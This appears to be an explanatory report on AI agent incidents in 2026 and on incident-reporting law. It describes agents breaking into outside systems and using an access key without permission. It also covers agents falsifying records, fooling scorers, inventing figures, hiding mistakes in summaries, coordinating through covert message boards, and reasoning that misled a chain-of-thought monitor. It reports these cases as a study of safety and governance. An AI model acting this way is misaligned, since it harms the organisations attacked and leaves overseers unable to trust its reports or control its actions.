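By September, Anthropic had tested that explanation and largely withdrawn it. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the rest of the task, were much more likely to interpret it as coming from real systems. Anthropic concluded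 that the model had been reasoning towards the answer that let it continue. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what they wrote.

Reruns also made the research model's decision to stop less reassuring. The model carried on attacking in most of them, so the single original run had made it look more cautious than it was.

Opus 4.7 had a different weakness. It recognised that its target was real but assumed the exercise covered that target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

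Anthropic had seen milder versions of this behaviour before. Its published model descriptions reported that Fable 5 had reasoned its way into fixing prices in a simulated business, and that Mythos Preview had searched for users' login details. These earlier cases shared a mechanism with the later break-ins, but the company's pre-release checks did not reveal how severe the problem was. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

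Many of these incidents involved tasks that could not be finished as intended. OpenAI's agents had missing files and flaws they could not exploit, Anthropic's research model could not reach its assigned target, and the model with the government form had lost its practice copy. An agent that has learned to persist will look for another way to finish. To test whether flawed training tasks encourage this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, that model was willing to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while the company's production models did not misbehave as much. The experiment supports the view that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but it does not show that it did so at OpenAI or with Mythos 5. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the cause of its biased reasoning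 and found no single cause.

In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Both newer models acted only after writing that the environment was simulated. They were right, so it is hard to tell from this experiment how they would behave on real systems.

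The company also checked whether its monitors would have caught the break-ins. Its new live monitors caught such behaviour reliably. But another monitor, which reads a model's chain of thought afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

### What the companies changed

The table gives the main pauses and restrictions and the last reported status of each.

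| Date in 2026 | Change | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. | Still blocked in its report of 26 August |
| 23 July | Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations. | Resumed by 31 August, with new controls |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped training and using the research model and others derived from it. | Model copies in restricted storage on 26 August |
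| August | OpenAI delayed the release of Astra. | Ended with the release in September |
| August | Anthropic disclosed that it had paused higher-risk training for several weeks. | Mostly resumed by 31 August, with some environments still paused |
| October | Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. | In force when announced on 9 October |

The pauses gave the companies time to build controls meant to last longer. During its pause, Anthropic built a fail-closed monitor. If an agent tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets online, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company now asks outside testers to have the model probe the test environment for weaknesses before the real test begins, and to confirm that each task has a solution. It also wants prompts to tell a model not to use the internet, rather than that there is no internet.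 If the connection turns out to be open, that instruction still applies, but a model told there was no internet has a reason to disbelieve what it finds.

Developers give up less by adopting these measures than by stopping development, and can keep them in place more easily. Their success depends partly on people acting on what the monitors find. Anthropic admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct reports of flawed training environments as false alarms.

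### Was it a warning shot?

Some safety researchers called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot, a limited failure that people take as evidence of a larger danger. The case is strong in some respects. Hundreds of agents worked together against a real company without anyone telling them to, and some falsified their records. The harm was small enough to repair, and OpenAI could study the agents' reasoning in detail.

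Governments took some action in response. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. On 9 October, the Trump administration's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies must notify affected parties and repair the harm when their models cause an incident. PJ Media points out that the Force's statement set no penalties for companies that stay silent.

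Notifying the affected party does not guarantee that the public finds out. In early October, Anthropic told Georgia's secretary of state and the White House that Claude had bypassed a fee for election data. According to The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State’s Voter Data*, federal officials urged the state to disclose this, but the public learned of it only on 25 October, from the press.

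The incidents also fed a debate about slowing AI development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In November, federal policy still relied heavily on companies policing themselves, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Outside testing had not clearly expanded either. Infosecurity Magazine cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before the model's release.

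In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Most of that period came before the break-in at Hugging Face in July, so the estimate is weak evidence of how Anthropic responded and does not prove that the company ignored its own warning. Comparing the months before and after July would be a better test, but METR's published estimate does not separate them.

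Others thought the coverage exaggerated the danger. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the break-ins by Anthropic's models happened because the test environment accidentally gave the models false information, which they believed, and not because a model decided to escape. Some headlines support the complaint about coverage. The New Republic's referred to "voter data", but Anthropic said Claude had collected total vote counts and no individual voter records. Anthropic also found no sign in the four break-ins that the models coordinated, evaded oversight or had goals beyond their assigned tasks.

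The Next Web is right about how Anthropic's models got online, but this doesn't explain what they did there. Mythos 5 kept going as the evidence that its targets were real became clearer, and it also misbehaved in AISI's tests, which deliberately gave it internet access. OpenAI's agents had to break through their isolation. These cases support a fairly specific warning that capable agents may do serious harm to finish a task. They are much weaker evidence that agents want power or freedom for its own sake.

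Both companies also stress that the safeguards on their public products would have caught or blocked most of this behaviour. That is reassuring for customers, but developers usually run their newest models in tests first, often with those safeguards off.

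## Do AI incident reporting rules capture the failures worth learning from?

Most of the agent incidents of 2026 became public because a company chose to disclose them or because outsiders found them. California and the European Union already had laws on AI incident reporting, and New York had passed one. But these laws mainly cover serious harm, and few of the incidents caused any.

### What the laws require

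Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets a reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 sets another for the largest general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares most of the definitions and deadlines in this table.

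| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | National authorities | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | December 2027 or August 2028 |
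| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the largest general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; a code of practice adds deadlines | August 2025 |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
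| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The same four kinds | A new state office | 72 hours | January 2027 |

Only Article 55 and SB 53 apply today. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the EU's high-risk rules. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 73 concerns only high-risk systems, so in practice companies should not have to report under it before those dates. New York's 72-hour deadline comes from the governor's announcement of the law.

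The code of practice for Article 55 is voluntary, but OpenAI has signed it in full. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives two of the code's reporting deadlines, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so they don't apply to failures it has not found. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI found the breach in August, while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

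Under a 15-day deadline, that email would have been on time if OpenAI had found the breach on or after 26 August, and up to 25 days late if it had found it earlier in the month. Either way, at least six weeks would have passed before the 15 days began.

### Would the Hugging Face breach have counted?

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) that leads to death or injury, loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face caused none of these harms.

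The remaining kind of incident does not require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in tests designed to provoke it does not count. OpenAI's agents tried to fool the scorer and falsified some of their records in a test designed to provoke hacking, not deception. Whether their behaviour qualified therefore probably depended on whether it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

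California officials said the breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the AI governance think tank GovAI. The state's attorney general opened an investigation in September anyway and later served OpenAI with a subpoena, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. A subpoena can obtain more detail than a short report. But officials can issue one only after they know something has happened, and in this case OpenAI and Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach publicly.

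OpenAI notified EU authorities. The code's category of serious cybersecurity breach seems the closest fit, and its five-day reporting period would have started on 20 July, when OpenAI learned of its role. But these reports go to officials, not the public, and GovAI notes that the EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers. The rules captured the event, but a competitor wanting to avoid the same failure had to rely on what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to publish.

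The Next Web notes that the agents' use of a dormant German wiki as a message board fits none of the code's categories cleanly. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events either.

### Waiting for harm

A rule based on actual harm would also have missed the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, which hurt nobody but foreshadowed Three Mile Island. Sidhu and colleagues found that most official definitions, including the AI Act's, leave out near misses. SB 53 is a partial exception because of its clause on deception. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set a much higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but the state then adopted California's definition.

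Near misses matter to regulators partly because serious accidents are rare. Suppose that agents escape from their test environments 50 times in a year and that each escape has a 1 in 50 chance of causing serious harm. If the rules required reports only of serious harm, a regulator would have a 36 per cent chance of receiving none all year (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Requiring a report of every escape would give it 50 cases from which to learn how agents get out and which safeguards stop them.

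There is no settled definition of an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harmful events and near misses as incidents, but found no consensus on the term as of July 2025. In October 2026, three US federal agencies proposed definitions that do not depend on harm. A "control incident" happens when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

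The table applies four definitions to four events. Except for California's decision on Hugging Face, the entries are interpretations of the definitions' wording, not official rulings.

| Event in 2026 | EU rules | SB 53 | AI Incident Database | Federal definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol deletes users' files and databases | Possibly, as serious harm to property | No | Yes | Probably |
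| Agents break into Hugging Face | Probably | No, officials said | Yes | Yes |
| Agents post on a German wiki | No clear category | Probably not | Doubtful | Yes |
| Agents build a message board inside OpenAI in May | No | Probably not | Doubtful | Yes, or a near miss |

The message board was the clearest precursor of the Hugging Face attack, and only the federal definition clearly captures it.

That definition has its own gap, because it depends on the word "uninstructed". If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent as having followed instructions. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, defends this distinction because a hijacked agent and one that crosses a boundary by itself are different problems. They are, but a company often can't tell which problem it has until it investigates, so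 it would be safer to report the incident before classifying it.

### The federal process so far

On 16 October, the standards agency NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten practices for handling incidents while companies train or test AI agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies ask companies to meet their legal duties first, then share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA.

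All ten practices are voluntary. In her National Law Review analysis *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the lawyer Frances Green expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably. If she is right, courts and insurers may give the practices some force before any legislature does.

A mandatory process may follow. President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and gave it until 1 February 2027 to send him recommendations. Its head, Jay Clayton, has said the Force is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Hoefer reports that the Force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, told CNBC that the government also wants to verify companies' safety claims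 itself, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

The Force already calls reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that there is no stated way to check compliance. For now, a company that finds a near miss in its own tests faces no stated penalty for keeping it from the federal government.

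NIST is also revising its general guidance on incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a possible new part on AI systems that cause harm without having been attacked. Conventional guidance is of little help in these cases because it assumes that someone has attacked the computer.

### What press-based databases miss

Public databases collect AI incidents independently of legal reporting requirements. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone and includes "near harm" events. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds cases in news articles.

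The OECD's monitor uses "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for events that could lead to it. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) labels the deletions an incident because users lost data. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) labels the closure of a safety team a hazard. This second label stretches the idea of a hazard, since reorganising a department is very different from a near-failure of equipment such as a valve. An AI system writes the monitor's explanations, so readers should check the labels against the original articles.

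A database built on news articles can include only what journalists find out. At least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed, so journalists had nothing to report. Journalists are also more likely to cover a famous company or a strange story. A false tip about a murder makes a better article than a wrongly denied insurance claim, even if such denials happen every day.

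Outside reports are still necessary because companies' own monitors miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. They add that some harm is spread so thinly across many people that the companies may never detect it. For example, if a hiring program slightly underrates older applicants, each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection.

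Incidents are also hard to count. The visa forms that Anthropic's models filed could be one incident or twenty, and Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's unsettled questions. A trend in the number of database entries is therefore weak evidence about whether AI is getting safer.

### OpenAI's reports on its own models

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI introduced a voluntary process for disclosing misalignment. Any employee can flag a case, and senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate and publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three disclosure tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within 6 business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI set no timetable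 for larger investigations and says the Hugging Face breach would have required one.

The company published six cases the same day. The discovery dates come from Financial Express.

| Discovered in 2026 | What the models did | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Agents told to use only local files shared their work through public websites. | 153 |
| 25 May | Models exchanged messages through Artifactory, OpenAI's internal software store. | 114 |
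| 25 May | A model used an exposed access key without permission, still failed to find some earnings figures and made them up. | 114 |
| 25 May | A model uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. | 114 |
| 9 July | Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol in training put instructions in their task summaries to hide mistakes from the user. | 69 |
| 9 August | An unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries of its own work. | 38 |

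These reports are useful because they describe mechanisms that other developers can look for. They also cover training, which the harm-based laws mostly miss. OpenAI says it will publish even when it has not fully fixed the behaviour, and each report is meant to include open questions as well as any harm. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company admitting that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

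The messages on Artifactory appear to be the board that preceded the Hugging Face attack. If the 12-day target had applied from 25 May, OpenAI would have published that case by about 10 June, a month before the attack. The process also sends such cases to senior staff, which might have helped because the leaders of OpenAI's response in early July did not know about the board. But somebody would still have had to recognise that the board was worth flagging.

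However, OpenAI chooses what to publish, and outsiders cannot tell what it left out. The company also warns that the six cases do not indicate how often its models misbehave. To estimate that rate, outsiders would need to know how many runs OpenAI searched and how good its search was. Even the newest case took about 27 business days from discovery to publication, more than double the longer target, although OpenAI found it before the process existed.

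The process also guarantees no deadline for notifying affected organisations. OpenAI told journalists in Singapore in October that it contacts an organisation as soon as it is confident of an incident, but it did not commit to a time limit. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said that some governments want a deep analysis first and others want to know at once. A short first notice followed by a full report would suit both groups.

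### What GovAI would change

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations to American states and the EU:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to the company running it.
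5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two recommendations would have brought the May message board within the rules. The third addresses a weakness of the METR and Redwood inquiry, which is that OpenAI invited it and limited its period. An investigator with legal powers could have asked why staff missed the early signs. Tracing matters because Hugging Face had to work out from its own evidence who had attacked it, which a smaller company might not have managed to do.

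Aviation's experience suggests that the last recommendation, though easy to overlook, matters a great deal. Annex 13, the treaty rules on air accidents, obliges countries to answer safety recommendations. Without some duty to respond, an AI regulator could collect excellent reports that lead to no changes.

### The records an investigator needs

An agent's final answer rarely shows how the agent reached it. Under the federal practices, developers should preserve the model's weights, saved versions from its training, the test environment and the network logs. They should also preserve the agent's written reasoning and its tool calls, including actions the system rejected. A blocked attempt to reach the internet does no harm, but it shows investigators that the agent tried to connect.

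Developers need to save the exact version of everything because agents often behave differently when rerun. Participants in a NIST workshop in May raised this difficulty, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Investigators also need organisational records, such as those showing who approved a test and who dismissed an alarm. Without these, they could explain how the agent reached the internet but not why nobody stopped it.

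How long to keep the records depends on how long failures stay hidden. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, lists some of the delays. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false police tip. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days would still have had those for the police tip, but not those for the Gemini breach or the Anthropic break-in that went unnoticed for about seven months. A year seems a sensible minimum for keeping logs of agents that can reach the internet.

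Agents can also falsify records, as some of OpenAI's did. The agencies therefore want tamper-resistant logs that agents cannot reach, and models from a different family to cross-check the facts alongside human reviewers. The TechRadar article recommends that organisations that agents attack keep their own logs, since the agent does not write those. Its author's company sells security services, so he has an interest in that advice, but Hugging Face's server logs proved him right. He also objects that the federal practices mainly address the laboratories and offer little to the organisations their agents break into.

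### Would candid reports be used against the people who write them?

A good incident report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that the same facts would help a plaintiff or a prosecutor. Companies can respond by writing less. The National Law Review advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This can keep the findings out of court, but it may also keep them from everyone else who could learn from them.

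*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes to shield companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a kind of bond in advance and get it back in stages for reporting in good faith. A broad shield could protect negligence, however. Clayton says that a company whose product hacks a website is responsible for the hack.

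ASRS, the confidential reporting scheme for American pilots, is a workable compromise because its immunity does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. An AI version could stop regulators from using the report itself as evidence while still letting victims sue over the harm. But a large developer may risk billions, where a pilot risks only a licence, so protection that persuades pilots to report may not persuade a company. GovAI's proposal to start with trial schemes is therefore sensible.

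### Confidentiality and privacy

Some details should stay secret, at least for a while, because publishing a working escape route before other companies have closed it would help attackers. Developers could share such details privately, as members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to do. Their agreement covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, but none of these categories clearly includes a model that breaks its own limits. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the members use the agreement.

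Longer logs also retain more of what users typed. Sidhu and colleagues warn that people can sometimes be identified even after a company has removed their names. Tests and training runs that contain no customer data avoid most of this conflict between logging and privacy, so lawmakers could demand full records there first. For ordinary use, a developer could keep the agent's actions for a year and delete the surrounding conversation sooner, unless a monitor had flagged it. Investigators would lose some context, which matters when the cause is an ambiguous instruction.

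### Too many reports

A wide definition of near misses could give a regulator more reports than it can review. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, its automatic filter picked out 9.2 million, and closer review found four serious break-ins. An official who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 years of full-time work. Companies therefore have to do most of the sorting, which gives them room to do it in their own favour.

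*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and discusses combining mandatory thresholds with voluntary channels. For AI agents, the threshold could be an event that anyone can recognise, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission. Companies could report minor cases as monthly totals, along with the number of runs they searched. An official could read these figures in minutes, and they would show how often such cases occur, which OpenAI's six reports do not.

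### Rules that cover only frontier models

Whether New York's law applies to a model depends on the money and computing power used to train it. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that risk depends at least as much on how freely an agent acts, what tools it has and where people use it. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on ordinary local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

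Developers also can't monitor models that others download and run, so they may not know of failures to report. When Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, the model's Chinese developer could not see what the model did there. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties along the whole supply chain, including for companies that deploy models. They also say that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and that making reports easier to file would help.

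Starting with frontier developers is still reasonable, because a few large companies are easier to supervise than thousands of small ones and most of the known agent break-ins came from their tests. But those companies also keep the most records and have searched them most thoroughly. A small firm whose agent accessed someone else's server without permission may have no logs that would show it.

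## Can a safety measure make the eventual failure worse?

People can learn from small failures how to prevent large ones, but a safety measure that prevents the small ones leaves them less to learn from. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) go further in *AI Safety*, arguing that some AI safety measures do more harm than good because they only postpone failure until the systems are more powerful.

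The three philosophers, whose paper appeared in Philosophical Studies in 2025, assume that AI could destroy humanity. They present their argument as a puzzle in which reasoning that looks sound leads to a conclusion hardly anyone would accept, and they ask which premise we should give up.

### The doomed climber

A rock climber four feet off the ground is certain to fall, and she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. If she falls now, she will break a few bones. With the chalk, she will climb higher before she falls, and the fall may kill her. It would be wrong to give her the chalk, even though it is safety equipment.

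The version for AI has four premises:

1. Certain failure: a safety failure will happen.
2. Getting worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt the safety measure than if we don't.
4. Common decency: if we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't take it.

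If all four premises are true, we should not adopt the measure. Cappelen and colleagues define a "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though they think other definitions would work too. The second and third premises concern what we should expect on average, so a few exceptions don't refute them. A climber might land on a pillow after a high fall and on a spike after a low one, but high falls are still worse on average.

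The argument applies only when a safety measure lets something dangerous keep growing. Anthropic's broad block on biology questions in Fable 5 is a partial example, because it made the model's answers safer but also let the company release a more powerful model sooner. The argument does not apply to sterilising a scalpel or locking a door, since neither makes scalpels or burglars more dangerous over time.

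### Can safety stay ahead of danger?

Cappelen and colleagues sort the possible replies into optimism, mitigation and holism. Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve enough that the disaster never comes. This requires safety to improve faster than the danger grows. If safety measures only make disasters rarer, AI will have had longer to become more powerful by the time the next one arrives.

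Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can be made near-perfect. One reason is what they call bottlenecking. Every safety measure depends at some point on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a switch that cuts the power, and there is a limit to how reliable these can become. They also describe a "perfection barrier". Near-perfect safety requires very fine control, while almost any careless use of great power does damage, and precision can be disproportionately hard, just as hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board.

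More powerful AI might also be better at making AI safe, but according to the "equilibrium fluctuation" argument, danger will still sometimes run ahead of safety, even if the two grow at the same rate on average. If Superman and Lex Luthor both keep getting stronger, disaster strikes the first time Luthor has the advantage, and the later that happens, the worse the disaster is.

Whether this makes failure certain depends on how the risk changes over time. A constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to about 5 per cent over 50 years and 63 per cent over 1,000. But if the annual risk starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every ten years, the total never exceeds about 2 per cent. For failure to be certain, bottlenecking therefore has to keep the annual risk above some fixed level. The common cause in the voting example set such a limit, but engineers could lower it by reducing what the channels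 shared. Cappelen and colleagues do not estimate this limit for AI, so the first premise is less secure than the word "certain" suggests.

### Softening the fall

Mitigation means accepting that a failure will come and limiting the damage, like putting a net under the climber. It targets the second premise, since a more powerful AI need not do more harm if something contains it. Graceful failure is a form of mitigation. Developers try to limit the damage from AI agents' failures by using fallback models, limited permissions and reversible actions.

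Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation faces the same three problems. It depends on fallible people and equipment, and it can fall behind as AI grows more powerful. They argue that the perfection barrier is even higher for mitigation because undoing damage is harder than preventing it. Smoothing out the ripples from a rock thrown into a pond would take far more precision than throwing the rock, and deaths can't be undone at all.

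Mitigation could make the eventual failure worse if it delays the failure or makes its timing less predictable. For example, if the damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If mitigation makes the failure equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the average date stays the same, but the expected damage rises to 125, the average of 25 and 225.

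The pond comparison works for repairs made after a failure, but many graceful designs limit the harm beforehand. For example, an agent with no access to the payroll can't make changes to it that someone would have to undo. Cappelen and colleagues come close to accepting this when they imagine handles fixed to the rock face. Handles would let the climber go higher, but she could also grab one as she fell, so the fall might do less harm despite the extra height. They say that climbing with handles "could be a great idea", and they object to ordinary mitigation only if it speeds up the development of more powerful AI.

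Their argument is therefore much weaker against graceful failure than against measures that only delay failure. However, graceful failure works only if its limits hold. OpenAI's agents got through the isolation meant to contain them, and a limit that holds against this year's models may not hold against next year's.

### Looking past the first failure

Holists accept that a safety measure may make the first failure worse, but they also judge the measure by everything that happens afterwards. Cappelen and colleagues say that this view challenges the third premise. It seems to be better understood as a challenge to the second, because a holist can agree that AI will be more powerful at its first failure and still deny that the world will be worse overall.

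Some holists think the benefits of AI will outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues find this too speculative to rely on, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

Others think that if a catastrophe is coming anyway, we should still prevent the smaller disasters before it. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but answer that with AI nobody can be so sure the later disasters will happen, and that an early disaster might lead people to prevent the next one. Preventing small disasters could also make the final one come sooner, if AI that seems safe attracts more investment.

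The remaining form of holism is the view that people learn more from a serious first failure than from a mild one, as a climber learns more from a broken ankle than from a bruise. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. But this reply treats the climbs as separate, while the holist argues that one fall changes how people climb next time.

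A safety measure also has a drawback if it prevents a small early failure that would have taught people how to avoid a large one.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. An early failure costs 10 and a late one costs 100. Without the safety measure, the early failure happens. The late one follows unless the early one teaches people enough to prevent it, which has probability q. The expected loss is:

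10 + 100(1 − q)

With the measure, the early failure never happens, so nobody learns from it, and the late failure costs 100. The measure raises the expected loss if q is greater than 0.1. If q is 0.3, for example, the expected loss is 80 without the measure and 100 with it.

The low threshold of 0.1 applies only if the late failure is certain to happen without a lesson. If it would instead happen with probability L, the expected loss is 10 + 100L(1 − q) without the measure and 100L with it, so the measure does harm only if q is greater than 0.1/L.

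The measure may also reduce the damage of the late failure, as the handles do. If it removes a share m of that damage, the loss with the measure falls to 100L(1 − m), and it does harm only if:

q > m + 0.1/L

The table shows how high q has to be before the measure does more harm than good.

| Chance of the late failure without a lesson (L) | Measure only postpones failure | Measure also halves the late damage |
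|---|---|---|
| 100% | Above 0.1 | Above 0.6 |
| 50% | Above 0.2 | Above 0.7 |
| 20% | Above 0.5 | Never |
| 10% | Never | Never |

The case against the measure is strong only in the top left of the table, where catastrophe is likely and the measure only delays it. It also depends on how much harm the early failure does. If that harm were 40 instead of 10, q would have to exceed 0.4 in the top left cell. People can learn from mild accidents with little harm, but they may also find them easier to ignore.

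So far the example assumes that people learn nothing from a failure that the measure blocks. Let r be the probability that they learn enough from the blocked failure to prevent the late failure. If the late failure is otherwise certain and the measure does not reduce its damage, the measure does harm only when q exceeds r by more than 0.1.

For example, if an accident would lead to the necessary changes 40 per cent of the time and a near miss 35 per cent, the expected loss is 70 without the measure and 65 with it. If people took the near miss as proof that the safeguards work, the 35 per cent might fall to 10, and the expected loss with the measure would rise to 90. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments suggest that people often interpret near misses this way. A safeguard that hides what it has stopped is therefore more likely to do harm in the long run than one that reports it.

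### Levees and forest fires

Flood defences can increase the eventual loss. In the 1940s the American geographer Gilbert White argued that levees encourage people to build on flood plains, so a flood that overtops the levee destroys far more. After Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of New Orleans in 1965, the US Army Corps of Engineers planned stronger defences and counted the new building they would make possible as a large part of their benefit. When the defences failed in Hurricane Katrina in 2005, many of the neighbourhoods that had grown up behind them flooded.

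Levees can still be worth building. If a levee cuts the chance of a flood from 1 in 10 a year to 1 in 100, the value of the property behind it would have to grow more than tenfold before the average annual loss rose. But the worst single flood can still be much worse than before. The claim that safe-looking AI attracts investment describes a version of the same effect, and it depends on people reacting strongly enough to cancel the gain in safety.

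Putting out forest fires can make later fires worse. From 1935 until the 1970s, the US Forest Service aimed to control every fire by ten o'clock the next morning. In the dry pine forests of the American West, frequent small fires had cleared the undergrowth. Without them, fuel built up until fires burned hot enough to kill mature trees. Suppression explains only part of the change, because hotter, drier weather has also made fires worse, and suppression made less difference in forests that naturally burn at most once a century.

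Early failures would probably be less useful in AI than the comparison with forest fires suggests. A small fire removes fuel whether or not anybody learns from it, but a small AI accident leaves the later danger in place unless people act on it.

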